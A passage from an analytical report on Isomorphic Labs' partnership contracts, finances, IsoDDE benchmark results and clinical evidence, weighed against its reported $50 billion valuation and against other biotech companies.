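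MSD, known as Merck in the United States, followed on 19 November, two days after Isomorphic announced the Series C. Its contract covers a single cancer target. Robinson (2026) reported in *MSD & Isomorphic Labs Partner on Oncology AI Drug Discovery* that MSD will supply some of its own data for Isomorphic's models. Morningstar's *Merck, Isomorphic Labs Enter Strategic Research Collaboration* (2026) lists the types of payment but no amounts.

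| Partner | Announced | Scope | Upfront | Possible milestones | Royalties on sales |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eli Lilly | January 2024 | Several targets, small molecules | $45 million | Up to $1.7 billion | Up to low double digits |
| Novartis | January 2024 | Three targets, small molecules | $37.5 million | Up to $1.2 billion | Mid-single to low double digits |
| Novartis expansion | February 2025 | Up to three more programs | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Same terms as before |
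| Johnson & Johnson | January 2026 | Several targets, several kinds of drug | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
| MSD | November 2026 | One cancer target, small molecules | Amount not disclosed | Amount not disclosed | Tiered, rates not disclosed |

The division of labour is clearest in the two newer contracts, with Johnson & Johnson and MSD. Isomorphic designs molecules by computer for Johnson & Johnson, which tests them in the laboratory and continues their development. MSD is responsible for preclinical work, human trials, manufacturing and sales. The Lilly and Novartis announcements do not describe this division, but both deals include royalties for Isomorphic, so the partners presumably sell the drugs.

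It is hard to infer much from the missing amounts. Biotechnology companies usually like to publicise large payments, so these may have been modest. But Isomorphic was much better known by 2026 and had less need to publicise them. Johnson & Johnson and MSD would not have to report a $50 million payment separately to their shareholders, because it would be too small.

### How a contract pays out

After the upfront payment, the partner usually pays in stages. A small first milestone payment might be due when the partner accepts a molecule as a drug candidate, and others follow at the start of each trial phase. The largest payments generally depend on approval and on annual sales passing set levels, such as $500 million or $1 billion. MSD's contract appears to follow this pattern, since it has research, development, regulatory and commercial milestones.

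Isomorphic would receive the full headline total only if every program succeeded and every drug sold very well, which almost never happens. Most candidates fail in trials, and a partner can usually also drop a promising one because a competitor is ahead or the partner's priorities have changed. Isomorphic then loses the remaining payments for that program, even if its molecule worked as designed.

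The average share of these totals that companies collect is difficult to establish, because they rarely publish payment schedules and often drop programs quietly. A worked example can show the likely scale. If Novartis's $1.2 billion is split equally among the three original targets, each program could earn $400 million. The schedule and probabilities below are invented, except for the 10% chance of approval once trials begin, which Nolan cited.

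| Event | Payment | Chance of reaching it | Expected payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novartis accepts a candidate | $10 million | 70% | $7 million |
| Phase 1 starts | $10 million | 50% | $5 million |
| Phase 2 starts | $20 million | 30% | $6 million |
| Phase 3 starts | $40 million | 10% | $4 million |
| Approval | $120 million | 5% | $6 million |
| Sales reach all agreed levels | $200 million | 2% | $4 million |
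| Total | $400 million | | $32 million |

On these assumptions, the average program earns 8% of its headline amount. That share would be higher if the contract paid more at the early stages, or if the drugs succeeded more often. If Isomorphic's models got every program into trials and doubled the chance that a drug in trials is approved, to 20%, the expected total would rise to $88 million, or 22% of the headline amount.

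The partners' choice of targets might reduce the odds of success. Fiona Marshall, who runs biomedical research at Novartis, said the company had picked "particularly challenging targets" for the first programs. Johnson & Johnson's contract also covers targets that have been difficult to drug. A drug that works against one of these targets could face less competition and sell better, but such programs are probably more likely to fail than average.

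Much of the money would also arrive late. A drug candidate takes 7 to 12 years to reach approval, so most approval payments would come in the 2030s. To an investor who requires a return of 10% a year, $120 million due in ten years is worth about $46 million today.

### Royalties and the option in the MSD contract

Unlike milestone payments, which are capped, royalties grow with sales. In a tiered royalty, the percentage rises as annual sales pass certain levels, and each rate normally applies only to the sales within its band. For example, a contract might pay 5% on the first $500 million of annual sales, 8% on the next $500 million and 11% on anything above $1 billion. A drug with annual sales of $2 billion would earn Isomorphic $25 million, $40 million and $110 million from the three bands, for a total of $175 million a year.

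An exceptional drug would bring in far more. MSD's cancer medicine Keytruda had sales of about $25 billion in the first nine months of 2026, according to Robinson. A flat 10% royalty on that would be $2.5 billion, nearly as much as all the possible Lilly and Novartis milestone payments combined. Very few drugs sell nearly as well as Keytruda, but investors in a company like Isomorphic are paying partly for the small chance that it will develop one that does.

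The MSD contract also lets Isomorphic pay part of the development costs in return for higher royalties. Suppose it could pay $200 million to raise its royalty by five percentage points on a drug that would sell $2 billion a year for ten years. If the drug succeeds, Isomorphic gets an extra $1 billion. At the start of trials, with a 10% chance of approval, the expected extra royalties are $100 million, half the cost. Just before Phase 3, with a 50% chance, they are $500 million. The option is therefore much more valuable if Isomorphic can wait for trial results before deciding, but the companies have not said when it must choose.

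This is one way the Series C could increase income from partners. Isomorphic can afford to use such an option, which a company short of cash would have to let lapse.

### The contracts compared with $50 billion

The disclosed upfront payments total $82.5 million, or less than 0.2% of $50 billion. The Lilly and Novartis milestones total $2.9 billion, or under 6%, if Isomorphic earns all of them. Isomorphic Labs (2024) described the two deals as potentially worth "nearly $3 billion", excluding royalties, which is accurate as a maximum. pharmaphorum's statement that the two partners had "pledged" almost $3 billion makes the money sound much more certain than it is.

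At 8%, the $2.9 billion of milestones would produce about $230 million, and at the more optimistic 22%, about $640 million. With the upfront payments, the two contracts would bring in $0.3 billion to $0.7 billion before royalties, spread over more than a decade.

The undisclosed contracts could raise this, but probably not enough to change the comparison. If Johnson & Johnson and MSD each agreed to the same payments as Lilly, and Novartis doubled its original contract, the four partnerships would have a headline value of about $7.7 billion, roughly 15% of the $50 billion valuation. These assumptions are generous, since MSD's contract covers only one target. If Isomorphic then received all the upfront money and 22% of the milestones, it would collect about $1.9 billion, or less than 4% of the valuation.

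Investors who bought at a $50 billion valuation must therefore have expected most of the value to come from royalties, future contracts or Isomorphic's own drugs. In May 2026, R&D World described the existing partnerships as sources of revenue and validation while the company's own programs mature. The validation is probably worth more than the revenue so far.

Partners are well placed to judge Isomorphic's models because their chemists can make and test the molecules. But a first contract is weak evidence of the models' quality, since it costs a large drug company little. Novartis paid $12.5 million upfront for each of its original targets, and it spends roughly $10 billion a year on research and development. Its decision to add programs in 2025 is better evidence, because by then it had seen a year of Isomorphic's work. Marshall said the collaboration had explored "new chemical spaces"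 beyond the reach of traditional methods. However, Novartis added "up to" three programs, so it may have committed to fewer.

Neither Lilly nor Novartis appears to have announced a milestone payment to Isomorphic, though some may have been made, since small research milestones often go unannounced. Isomorphic reported positive preclinical results with partners in its Series C announcement, and such results can trigger early payments. BioSpace noted in May that the company had not yet disclosed a molecule or reached human trials, so the larger payments are almost certainly years away.

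### The British accounts

Isomorphic Labs Limited, the British company, reported no turnover in 2023, according to Sifted. Its loss after tax rose from £17 million in 2022 to £60 million, and its research and development spending rose from £12 million to £49 million. The company filed its 2024 accounts on 30 September 2025. Endole's summary of them includes the number of employees and the balance sheet but does not give figures for turnover or loss.

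| | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turnover | Not given | None | Not given |
| Research and development | £12 million | £49 million | Not given |
| Staff costs | £7 million | £20 million | Not given |
| Loss after tax | £17 million | £60 million | About £72 million (estimate) |
| Employees | 43 | 71 | 125 |
| Net assets at year end | Not given | £12 million | £123 million |

The 2024 loss in the table is an estimate from the balance sheet. A company's net assets are what it owns minus what it owes. They rise when shareholders put money in and fall when the company makes a loss, so in millions of pounds

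loss ≈ opening net assets + new money from shareholders − closing net assets = 12.1 + 182 − 122.6 = 71.5

The estimate assumes that the American holding company paid the full £182 million for shares and contributed nothing else in 2024. It is probably a little low because this method leaves out the cost of paying staff partly in shares, which increases a company's loss but doesn't change its net assets.

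If the estimate is about right, the loss grew by a fifth while the number of employees grew by three-quarters. If the loss had risen as fast as the workforce, it would have been about £106 million. The difference could be partly due to income from partners, tax relief for research, costs moved to other companies in the group, or employees who joined late in the year.

Partner income can take years to appear in a company's accounts, even after the cash has arrived. A company that receives $45 million for several years of research generally records the income gradually, as it does the work, and counts the rest as a liability because it still owes the partner that research. Sifted reported that Lilly and Novartis signed their contracts in the last quarter of 2023 and that the British company recorded $583,000 of operating income from them that year. If the combined upfront payments were spread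 evenly over three years, they would come to about $75,000 a day, so $583,000 would be about eight days' income. That would fit contracts signed at the very end of December, though the actual schedule is not public.

The same upfront payments were worth about £65 million. Spread over two to four years, they would have added £16 million to £32 million to income in 2024. This could explain much of the gap between the estimated loss and £106 million, if the British company received the money.

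### What the accounts may leave out

The British company's accounts might not include everything that partners pay. Another company in the group, such as the American parent, could have signed some of the contracts and received the income. The Johnson & Johnson press release identifies the partner's legal entity as Janssen Biotech, Inc., but refers to the other side only as Isomorphic Labs. The $583,000 recorded in 2023 suggests that the British company received at least some of the income from the first two contracts, but there is no similar evidence for the later ones.

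The British company's 2023 accounts also suggest that it may have owned the results of its research. In many international groups, the parent owns the patents and pays a foreign subsidiary to do research, covering its costs plus a small margin, so the subsidiary reports turnover and a modest profit every year. The British company instead reported no turnover and a large loss, so it was apparently doing research at its own expense. The group could have changed this arrangement when outside investors arrived in 2025.

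Some costs are probably missing from the accounts as well. Isomorphic has offices in Lausanne and Cambridge, Massachusetts, and the staff there may work for local companies. If so, the 125 employees counted in 2024 exclude them. The accounts might also understate the cost of computing if Alphabet supplied it cheaply. In its press releases, Isomorphic has stressed its access to "massive computing power" but has not said who pays for it or how much.

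The British company's bank balance also does not show how much money the group had. The company held £26 million in cash at the end of 2024, out of total assets of £213 million. The other £187 million could include equipment, payments due from partners or money lent to other companies in the group. Large groups often pool their cash, which can make a subsidiary look short of money when it is not.

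The accounts for 2025 were due by 30 September 2026, seven weeks before the Series C announcement, but press reports on the round do not appear to quote them. They should be the first to cover a period after outside investors joined, and could show whether spending rose sharply once the $600 million arrived. They would not cover the last two funding rounds, the Johnson & Johnson and MSD contracts, or hiring in 2026.

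### Spending the $5 billion

The group's current spending is not public, so no one outside the company can estimate with any confidence how long the $5 billion will last. The older figures mainly show how much the company's plans have grown. The estimated loss for 2024 was about $90 million, less than 2% of what Isomorphic raised in November 2026.

Spending has almost certainly risen since then. R&D World reported in May 2026 that Isomorphic had 17 active programs and planned to hire in AI, engineering, drug design and clinical development at all three sites. By November, it had more than 20 programs. The cost of each will rise steeply if it reaches human trials, because a single Phase 3 trial of a cancer drug can cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Partners will pay most of that cost for the drugs they take forward. For Isomorphic's own drugs, its costs depend on how many it takes into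 trials and how far it takes them before licensing them to a larger firm.

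## Evidence that the technology and the drugs work

The main public evidence that Isomorphic's software can design drugs good enough to test is Isomorphic Labs' *Accurate Predictions of Novel Biomolecular Interactions with IsoDDE* (2026), a 27-page technical report released in February. The company has said much less about the drugs themselves, describing its preclinical results without publishing them. The only AI-designed drugs with results in patients belong to other companies.

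### IsoDDE's test results

The report compares IsoDDE with other software at predicting how a small-molecule drug fits into a protein, how an antibody attaches to its target, how tightly a molecule binds, and where on a protein a drug could attach. Most of the figures below come from a trade article, *Isomorphic Labs unveils IsoDDE, a unified AI drug design engine*, and agree with the ratios in Isomorphic Labs' own summary (2026). *Deep Learning for Protein-Ligand Binding* provides the scores of Boltz-2, an open model from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, on the first two binding-strength tests.

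| Task | Test | IsoDDE | Other software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug in protein | Runs N' Poses, least familiar group | 50% correct | AlphaFold 3: 23.3% |
| Drug in protein | FoldBench | 76.0% correct | AlphaFold 3: 64.9% |
| Antibody on target | 334 unfamiliar complexes | 39% highly accurate | AlphaFold 3: 17%; Boltz-2: 2% |
| Antibody on target | FoldBench | 75.6% correct | AlphaFold 3: 47.9% |
| Binding strength | FEP+ 4 | Correlation 0.85 | FEP+: 0.78; Boltz-2: 0.66 |
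| Binding strength | OpenFE | Correlation 0.73 | FEP+: 0.72; Boltz-2: 0.62 |
| Binding strength | CASP16 | Correlation 0.75 | Next best: 0.65 |
| Finding pockets | All pockets | Score 0.75 | P2Rank: 0.51 |
| Finding pockets | Hidden pockets only | Score 0.17 | P2Rank: 0.10 |

Runs N' Poses probably has the most important result, which is that AlphaFold 3 and similar models do best on proteins and drugs that resemble their training examples. Some of their success is closer to memorization than to understanding. In one experiment, researchers altered proteins so that bulky amino acids filled the binding site. Such models still placed the drug there with high confidence, although it could not physically fit.

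*Have protein-ligand cofolding methods moved beyond memorisation?* (Škrinjar et al., 2025) introduced Runs N' Poses, a benchmark that groups protein and drug pairs by their similarity to the training data. In the least similar group, with similarity scores of 0 to 20 out of 100, IsoDDE predicted half the structures correctly and AlphaFold 3 less than a quarter. A company developing drugs for proteins that no existing drug targets will mostly work with unfamiliar pairs like these. Since IsoDDE got half of them wrong, Isomorphic's chemists still need to test its predictions in the laboratory.

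The antibody tests matter because Isomorphic plans to move beyond small molecules into "pretty much all modalities", as Hassabis told Bloomberg. The 2.3-fold gain over AlphaFold 3 applies only to highly accurate predictions, those scoring above 0.8 on the DockQ scale, which runs from 0 to 1. On FoldBench, where less exact predictions also count as correct, the gain is 1.6-fold. The share of highly accurate predictions rose from 39% to 59% when Isomorphic used more computing power to run the model from 1,000 random starting points for each of the 334 complexes.

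Chemists make hundreds of variants of a promising molecule to try to improve its binding strength. FEP+, the physics-based method in the table, simulates the forces between a drug and a protein. Each prediction can take many hours of computing and requires a detailed experimental structure, while IsoDDE does not need one. A correlation of 1 would mean that predictions and laboratory measurements rise and fall together perfectly.

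IsoDDE's correlation of 0.85 with the measurements, against 0.78 for FEP+, comes from a test with only four proteins. Squaring the correlations shows that IsoDDE's predictions account for 72% of the variation in the measurements and FEP+'s for 61%. On OpenFE, a broader test, the shares are 53% and 52%, which is effectively a tie. It is therefore safer to say that IsoDDE matches the physics-based method, at a much lower cost, than to say that it beats it. Its lead over Boltz-2 is large on both tests.

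Entrants in the 2024 CASP16 contest had to predict binding strengths before the organisers released the measurements. Isomorphic appears to have run IsoDDE on the same problems afterwards, so IsoDDE's score of 0.75 can be fairly compared with the entrants' scores only if its training data did not include the measurements.

The pocket test gives IsoDDE only a protein's amino acid sequence. IsoDDE clearly beats P2Rank, a widely used open program, but its score for hidden pockets, which open only when a drug binds, is a low 0.17 out of a possible 1. Isomorphic's example is cereblon, a protein that researchers had drugged through one main pocket for 15 years. Another team recently discovered a second, hidden pocket by experiment, and IsoDDE located both from the sequence. This is impressive, but Isomorphic chose the example knowing the answer, and one success does not show how often IsoDDE would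 find a pocket that nobody knew about.

None of these tests measures whether a molecule dissolves, survives in the bloodstream or poisons the liver. Isomorphic Labs says on its website that designing a medicine "demands more than structure prediction". The February report presented only some of IsoDDE's abilities, so the company may have good models for these properties, but it has not published benchmarks for them.

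### Secret data and open competitors

Outside scientists were impressed by the results but annoyed by the secrecy. Mohammed AlQuraishi, a computational biologist at Columbia University, is building open versions of AlphaFold. In Scientific American's *‘An AlphaFold 4’—scientists marvel at DeepMind drug spin-off’s exclusive new AI*, he called IsoDDE a major advance "on the scale of an AlphaFold4". He thought the results on unfamiliar molecules suggested that the company had done something new. He added, "The problem, of course, is that we know nothing of the details."

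Diego del Alamo, a structural biologist at the drug company Takeda, pointed out that Isomorphic had worked hard to obtain private structural data from industry. Nobody outside the company can tell how much of the improvement came from such data. Jaderberg replied that the models were "profoundly different" from other efforts and that the gains came from a combination of computing power, data and algorithms. He said the company had no plans to reveal more. Isomorphic also has other versions of IsoDDE, some for work with partners, that use different data.

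Gabriele Corso, who co-developed Boltz-2, doubted that private data was essential, because his own team was making large gains with public data. If he is right, the science is more impressive, but competitors can catch up without buying data. If private data was essential, Isomorphic's advantage may last longer, though a rich competitor could try to license similar data.

The secrecy also weakens the comparisons in the table. Pandit, Koodli and colleagues (2026), in *STORM*, left IsoDDE out of their tests for this reason. The technical report gives a cut-off date for the training data but does not describe the data, so a higher score might only reflect better data.

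STORM is a set of 15 small neural networks that do not use three-dimensional structure. They were trained on 1.7 million published measurements to predict which kinds of molecule bind to which kinds of protein. On FEP+ 4, OpenFE and CASP16, STORM did about as well as Boltz-2, even though Pandit and colleagues had removed close relatives of the test proteins from the training data for the first two. A model can evidently score fairly well on these tests by using past measurements, without simulating how a drug and a protein fit together. IsoDDE's scores are higher, and Isomorphic found that they held up for molecules unlike those in its training data, which is evidence that the model does more than look up similar molecules. Outsiders would need the training data to confirm Isomorphic's finding.

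They would also need access to the model, which Isomorphic does not sell or share. The newsletter AI4Science's *Introducing IsoDDE, ready or not* noted that third parties had no way to verify the results and that the company had not yet discussed laboratory tests of the new model's predictions. Partners such as Novartis have published no comparison of IsoDDE with other software.

Open competitors have since caught up on at least one task. In July, the OpenDDE Project (2026) released a free model and said in *Folding, Reasoning, and Scaling with Open-source Drug Discovery Engine* that it predicted structures as accurately as IsoDDE. The project reported a score of 70% on the FoldBench antibody test, though its own chart of antibody results still showed the model behind IsoDDE. Tamarind Bio then reran the test and reported in *The Open Models that Outperform AlphaFold3* that OpenDDE scored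 76.1%, just above IsoDDE's 75.6%. Two other new models scored 67.1% and 71.1%. On a stricter test that was less likely to overlap with the training data, the best version of OpenDDE led AlphaFold 3 by only 68.2% to 60.9%.

Tamarind sells access to these models, so it has a reason to present them favorably, and the runs may have used different amounts of computing from Isomorphic's. Even so, much of IsoDDE's published advantage on antibodies seems to have lasted only about five months. Isomorphic has presumably improved its models since February, but an investor at a $50 billion valuation could hardly count on a permanent lead in structure prediction. Isomorphic has to use the lead to produce good drugs while it lasts, or have other advantages that are harder to copy, such as private data and experienced chemists.

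### The drugs in development

In its Series C announcement, Isomorphic Labs reported "positive preclinical results" from its own programs and its work with partners. It named no target or molecule and gave no measurements, so "positive" could mean anything from a compound that binds its target in a test tube to one that shrinks tumours in several animal models without obvious side effects.

Some of this secrecy is normal. Drug companies often hide a molecule's structure until they have secured patents, and patent applications usually stay confidential for 18 months. But many biotechnology companies publish animal results or present them at conferences before their first trial, especially if they need to attract investors. Isomorphic has raised billions without doing so.

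In an essay marking Isomorphic Labs' first five years, Jaderberg described new molecules that had done well in laboratory tests, according to 新智元's *哈萨比斯嫡系交卷！AI用几天打穿10的60次方化学宇宙，制药业迎“iPhone时刻* (2026). Conventional screening tests a fixed library of between 100,000 and 1 billion compounds, but about 10^60 molecules might in theory work as small-molecule drugs. No computer could evaluate them all, so IsoDDE searches this space by generating candidates and improving them over several days.

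The essay illustrated the process with a chart for an unnamed protein, "Target D". This partly addresses the complaint that Isomorphic had not discussed laboratory work. However, without knowing the protein, other scientists cannot repeat the experiment or judge whether a conventional team would have found the target difficult.

Isomorphic's timetable for human trials has slipped at least once. In 2025, Hassabis told Bloomberg that the company's drugs would enter clinical trials by the end of that year. Pratty reported that he later said he had meant preclinical work, which the company had started. That explanation seems somewhat inconsistent with Fortune's July 2025 report that the company was preparing for its first human trials. The next goal for starting trials was the end of 2026, which Hassabis would not repeat in November.

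The delay may be short, because the regulatory submissions he described as on track are among the last steps before a trial. In the United States, a company can generally begin a trial 30 days after submitting its application unless the regulator objects. A first trial in early 2027 would be only a few months late, which is common in drug development. Companies normally list their trials on public registers, so the start will be easy to check.

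A longer delay would be expensive at this valuation. If all of Isomorphic's future income arrived a year later than investors expected, and they required a 10% annual return, that income would be worth 9% less today, which is about $4 billion of the $45 billion pre-money valuation.

### What preclinical results can prove

Isomorphic's leaders have made strong claims about its progress. When the company announced the Series B in May 2026, Jaderberg said "Our drug design engine works" and Hassabis called the approach "fundamentally sound". Jaderberg has also said that the company's hypothesis has been proven.

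Laboratory experiments can test whether AI can design molecules that bind to difficult proteins and have suitable chemical properties. A chemist makes the molecule, measures how tightly it binds, checks that it does not bind to similar proteins, and gives it to animals to see how long it lasts in the body. Isomorphic may well have designed molecules that passed these tests in several programs. It could also have shown that it produces such molecules faster than a conventional team, if it compared similar targets.

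The valuation depends most on the hypothesis that these molecules will help patients more often than other companies' drugs do. Preclinical work cannot establish that. Many drugs cure diseases in mice but not in people, partly because researchers create the disease artificially in the animals.

### Other companies' drugs in patients

The best-known test so far is a trial of rentosertib, Insilico Medicine's drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that gradually scars the lungs. Insilico used AI both to choose the target, a protein called TNIK, and to generate the molecule. *A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis* (Xu et al., 2025) reports the Phase 2a results from 71 patients at 22 sites in China. Researchers randomly assigned the patients to a placebo or one of three dosing schedules for 12 weeks. Neither patients nor doctors knew which treatment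 each patient was getting.

The trial mainly tested safety. Side effects were about as common with the drug as with the placebo, although some patients stopped treatment because of liver problems or diarrhoea. The amount of air patients could forcefully breathe out rose by an average of 98.4 ml in the group taking the highest single dose, 60 mg once a day, and fell by an average of 20.3 ml in the placebo group. Patients with this disease usually lose lung capacity over time, so an increase is encouraging.

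But there were only 18 patients in the 60 mg group and 17 in the placebo group. The 95% confidence intervals ran from 10.9 to 185.9 ml for the drug and from −116.1 to 75.6 ml for the placebo. Assuming the groups are independent, the difference is about 119 ml, with a 95% interval from roughly −11 to 248 ml. That range includes a large benefit but also, only just, no benefit. Twelve weeks is also short for a disease that progresses over years, and trials meant to support approval usually measure lung capacity after a year.

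Insilico announced in *Insilico Medicine Doses First Patient in GENESIS-IPF-3* (2026) that a larger, Phase 3 trial had begun on 9 September. The trial's lead investigator expects approval to take three to four years if all goes well.

Longer trials matter because early signs that a drug works can be wrong. Recursion, an American company that uses AI to analyse images of cells, tested a drug called REC-994 for a disease of blood vessels in the brain. After a year of treatment, scans showed tentative signs that the highest dose was shrinking patients' lesions. Longer follow-up did not confirm the trend, and Recursion dropped the drug in May 2025.

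Zasocitinib, Takeda's psoriasis pill, has much stronger results. In a Phase 2b trial of 259 patients, about two-thirds of those on the two highest doses had at least a 75% improvement in their skin after 12 weeks, compared with 6% on placebo. Takeda reported in December 2025 that the drug had met its main goals in Phase 3 and beaten apremilast, an established pill.

Zasocitinib is in some ways the closest precedent for Isomorphic. The American companies Nimbus and Schrödinger discovered it using Schrödinger's software, which includes FEP+, the physics-based method that IsoDDE matched or beat. Its target, TYK2, is one of the four proteins in the FEP+ 4 test. The drug is strong evidence that accurate predictions of binding can contribute to a successful medicine. However, Bristol Myers Squibb had already brought a TYK2 drug to market in 2022, so doctors knew that blocking the protein helped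 people with psoriasis. Nimbus and Schrödinger had to design a better molecule but did not have to establish that TYK2 was a good target.

No regulator had approved an AI-designed drug when Isomorphic closed its round in November 2026, as Dina reported, citing Bloomberg. That claim depends on what counts as AI-designed. Work on zasocitinib relied heavily on physics-based simulation, so some people would not call it AI-designed. In 2020, the British company BenevolentAI used AI to identify baricitinib, an existing arthritis drug, as a possible treatment for COVID-19. Regulators later approved that use, but chemists had designed the molecule years earlier by conventional means.

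### Success rates so far

*How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (Jayatunga and colleagues, 2024) counted results for drugs from AI-focused biotechnology companies up to the end of 2023. Of the 24 drugs that had completed Phase 1, 21 (about 88%) succeeded, compared with an industry average of 40% to 65%. Only ten had completed Phase 2, and four of those succeeded, which is close to the usual rate.

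| Phase | Successes | Success rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 | 21 of 24 | 88% | 68% to 97% |
| Phase 2 | 4 of 10 | 40% | 12% to 74% |

The Phase 1 result is promising, but some of the drugs were existing compounds that companies were testing for new diseases, or acted on familiar targets. Such drugs are less likely to cause unexpected problems than the new molecules Isomorphic is designing. The Phase 2 sample is too small to show whether AI helps, hurts or makes no difference.

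These figures are three years old, and there appears to be no comparable count that includes the trials completed since. In July 2026, *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?* (Bilodeau, 2026) still used a few closely watched drugs as clues to how well the technology works.

A higher Phase 1 success rate is valuable even if the Phase 2 rate stays the same. If half of ordinary drugs pass Phase 1 and 40% of those pass Phase 2, 20% get through both. Raising the Phase 1 rate to 88% brings that to 35%. But the company also pays for many more Phase 2 trials, and most of those still fail.

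### Why Phase 2 is the harder problem

The most common reason drugs fail in Phase 2 is that they do not help patients enough. A drug can bind its target perfectly and still not help if the target matters less in the disease than researchers thought. BenevolentAI's eczema drug BEN-2293 seems to have failed this way. In 2023 the company reported that patients in a Phase 2a trial tolerated the drug well, but that it did not reduce itching or inflammation significantly more than the placebo. Predicting binding more accurately would probably not have made the drug work.

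Better evidence about which proteins cause disease might help more. *Refining the impact of genetic evidence on clinical success* (Minikel et al., 2024) found that drugs in trials were 2.6 times as likely to reach approval if human genetics linked their target to the disease. IsoDDE's published tests do not cover the choice of target. The company plans to spend part of the Series C on the mechanisms of disease, which suggests that it is aware of the gap. Dogum, in *Top 12 AI Drug Discovery Signals Of 2026*, expects AI to help produce better drugs but is "highly doubtful" that it will cure most diseases within ten years, because too much about biology remains unknown.

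There is still a good case that better molecules would improve the odds in Phase 2. Some trials fail without properly testing the idea behind the drug, because too little of it reaches the target or side effects keep the dose too low. *Can the flow of medicines be improved?* (Morgan et al., 2012) reviewed 44 Pfizer programs that had reached a decision in Phase 2. In 43% of them, it was impossible to tell whether the company had tested the mechanism adequately. A more selective molecule lets doctors give a higher dose safely. Zasocitinib, for example, largely avoids the related JAK proteins, which are linked to the serious side effects of some older drugs. More precise molecules might have turned some of Pfizer's unclear results into successes, though not all of them.

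Better design could also produce drugs for targets that researchers know are important but have been unable to drug. Scientists learned in the early 1980s that mutations in the protein KRAS drive many cancers, but for three decades they found nowhere for a drug to attach. In 2013, chemists at the University of California, San Francisco, discovered a hidden pocket on one mutant form. The first drug to use it, sotorasib, reached the American market in 2021. If IsoDDE can reliably find such pockets, Isomorphic could choose targets with strong genetic evidence and avoid some of the usual risk in Phase 2. IsoDDE's low score on hidden pockets suggests that the version the company described in February 2026 cannot yet do so reliably.

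Faster design might also help, because a company that can produce good molecules against ten targets in the time others need for two can be wrong about more of them and still succeed. Each Phase 2 trial would still take years and cost tens of millions of dollars. If Isomorphic's first trial starts in 2027 and Phases 1 and 2 take the usual time, its first Phase 2 results will arrive between about 2030 and 2032.

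## Comparison with biotechnology companies

Investors who don't want to wait until 2030 for Isomorphic's Phase 2 results can already buy shares in companies whose drugs are past that stage, usually companies valued at much less than $50 billion. In spring 2026, a company worth $50 billion would have ranked third among the 594 listed companies in Stock Analysis' *Biotechnology*, behind Vertex and Regeneron.

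The table compares Isomorphic with other AI drug design companies, large listed biotechnology companies, and early-stage companies. The large listed group consists of every company on the Stock Analysis list worth $30 billion to $75 billion, to avoid selecting examples that suit an argument. The figure for Recursion's value comes from 虎嗅网's *AI制药史上最大融资来了* (2026), published the day after Isomorphic announced its round.

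| Group | Company | Value | Date of value | Most advanced drug | Yearly revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| | Isomorphic Labs | About $50 billion (reported) | November 2026 | Preclinical | Not published |
| AI design | Recursion | About $1.9 billion | November 2026 | Phase 2 | $59 million (2024) |
| AI design | Insilico Medicine | About $1.7 billion, at its listing price | December 2025 | Phase 3 | $86 million (2024) |
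| AI design | Schrödinger | About $1.3 billion | December 2025 | Phase 1, among its own drugs | $208 million (2024) |
| AI design | Chai Discovery | $1.3 billion | December 2025 | Preclinical | Not given |
| AI design | Xaira | Raised over $1 billion | April 2024 | Preclinical | Not given |
| AI design | Generate Biomedicines | Raised $273 million | September 2023 | Phase 3 | Not given |
| Large listed | Regeneron | $71.7 billion | Spring 2026 | Approved | $14.9 billion |
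| Large listed | argenx | $48.7 billion | Spring 2026 | Approved | $4.2 billion |
| Large listed | Alnylam | $40.1 billion | Spring 2026 | Approved | $4.3 billion |
| Large listed | BeOne | $32.7 billion | Spring 2026 | Approved | $5.3 billion |
| Early stage | Typical preclinical company | Under $0.5 billion | Rule of thumb | Preclinical | Little or none |
| Early stage | Moderna, when it listed | $7.5 billion | December 2018 | Phase 2 | $135 million (2018) |

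Isomorphic's $50 billion valuation is more than 25 times Recursion's, as 虎嗅网 pointed out, although Recursion has drugs in human trials. Without the $5 billion of new cash, the multiple is still about 24, and Recursion's value also includes some cash.

The values for Insilico, Schrödinger and Chai are about a year old and may have changed a lot. Chai raised another $400 million in July 2026, as Dina reported, probably at a higher valuation. Even so, each company would have to be worth roughly 30 to 40 times its value in the table to match Isomorphic. For Xaira and Generate, the table shows only money raised, which is a poor guide to value.

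Results so far do not explain why Isomorphic should be worth so much more than Insilico. Insilico has a lung drug in Phase 3, and its Hong Kong listing raised about $293 million, according to Dogum. Eli Lilly agreed to pay Insilico $115 million upfront in a deal worth up to about $2.75 billion. That upfront payment is larger than the $82.5 million total of Isomorphic's disclosed upfront payments, although partners normally pay more for an existing molecule than for a promise to design one. But on the public evidence, Insilico is ahead in trials and disclosed partner income, so a buyer of Isomorphic shares is relying on better technology and on drugs that do not exist yet.

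### What $50 billion buys elsewhere

The company closest to Isomorphic in value is argenx, a Dutch immunology business with revenue of $4.2 billion a year. At its spring share price, argenx was worth over $1 billion less than Isomorphic's reported $50 billion valuation. The US Food and Drug Administration first approved its drug Vyvgart in 2021 for a disease that weakens the muscles.

Regeneron was valued at about 43% more than Isomorphic. It had revenue of $14.9 billion, and its marketed products include Eylea for eye disease, Dupixent for immune disease and Libtayo for cancer, according to Multiples. Investors valued Regeneron at 4.8 times its yearly revenue and argenx at 11.5 times, with Alnylam and BeOne in between.

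The closest to an exception is Revolution Medicines, which fell just short of the group at about $29.5 billion. It had almost no revenue, and most of its value rested on daraxonrasib, a drug for pancreatic and other cancers. Investors will evidently value a company at tens of billions of dollars before it has sold a drug, but daraxonrasib had reached Phase 3, so they could judge it on results from patients.

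Takeovers show what buyers pay for whole companies, usually after examining confidential data. In the largest deals of recent years, buyers mostly bought drugs already on the market.

| Buyer | Company bought | Agreed | Price | Stage of the main drugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pfizer | Seagen | 2023 | $43 billion | Approved |
| AstraZeneca | Alexion | 2020 | $39 billion | Approved |
| Amgen | Horizon | 2022 | $27.8 billion | Approved |
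| Johnson & Johnson | Intra-Cellular | 2025 | $14.6 billion | Approved |
| Bristol Myers Squibb | Karuna | 2023 | $14 billion | Awaiting approval |
| Novartis | Avidity | 2025 | $12 billion | Phase 3 |

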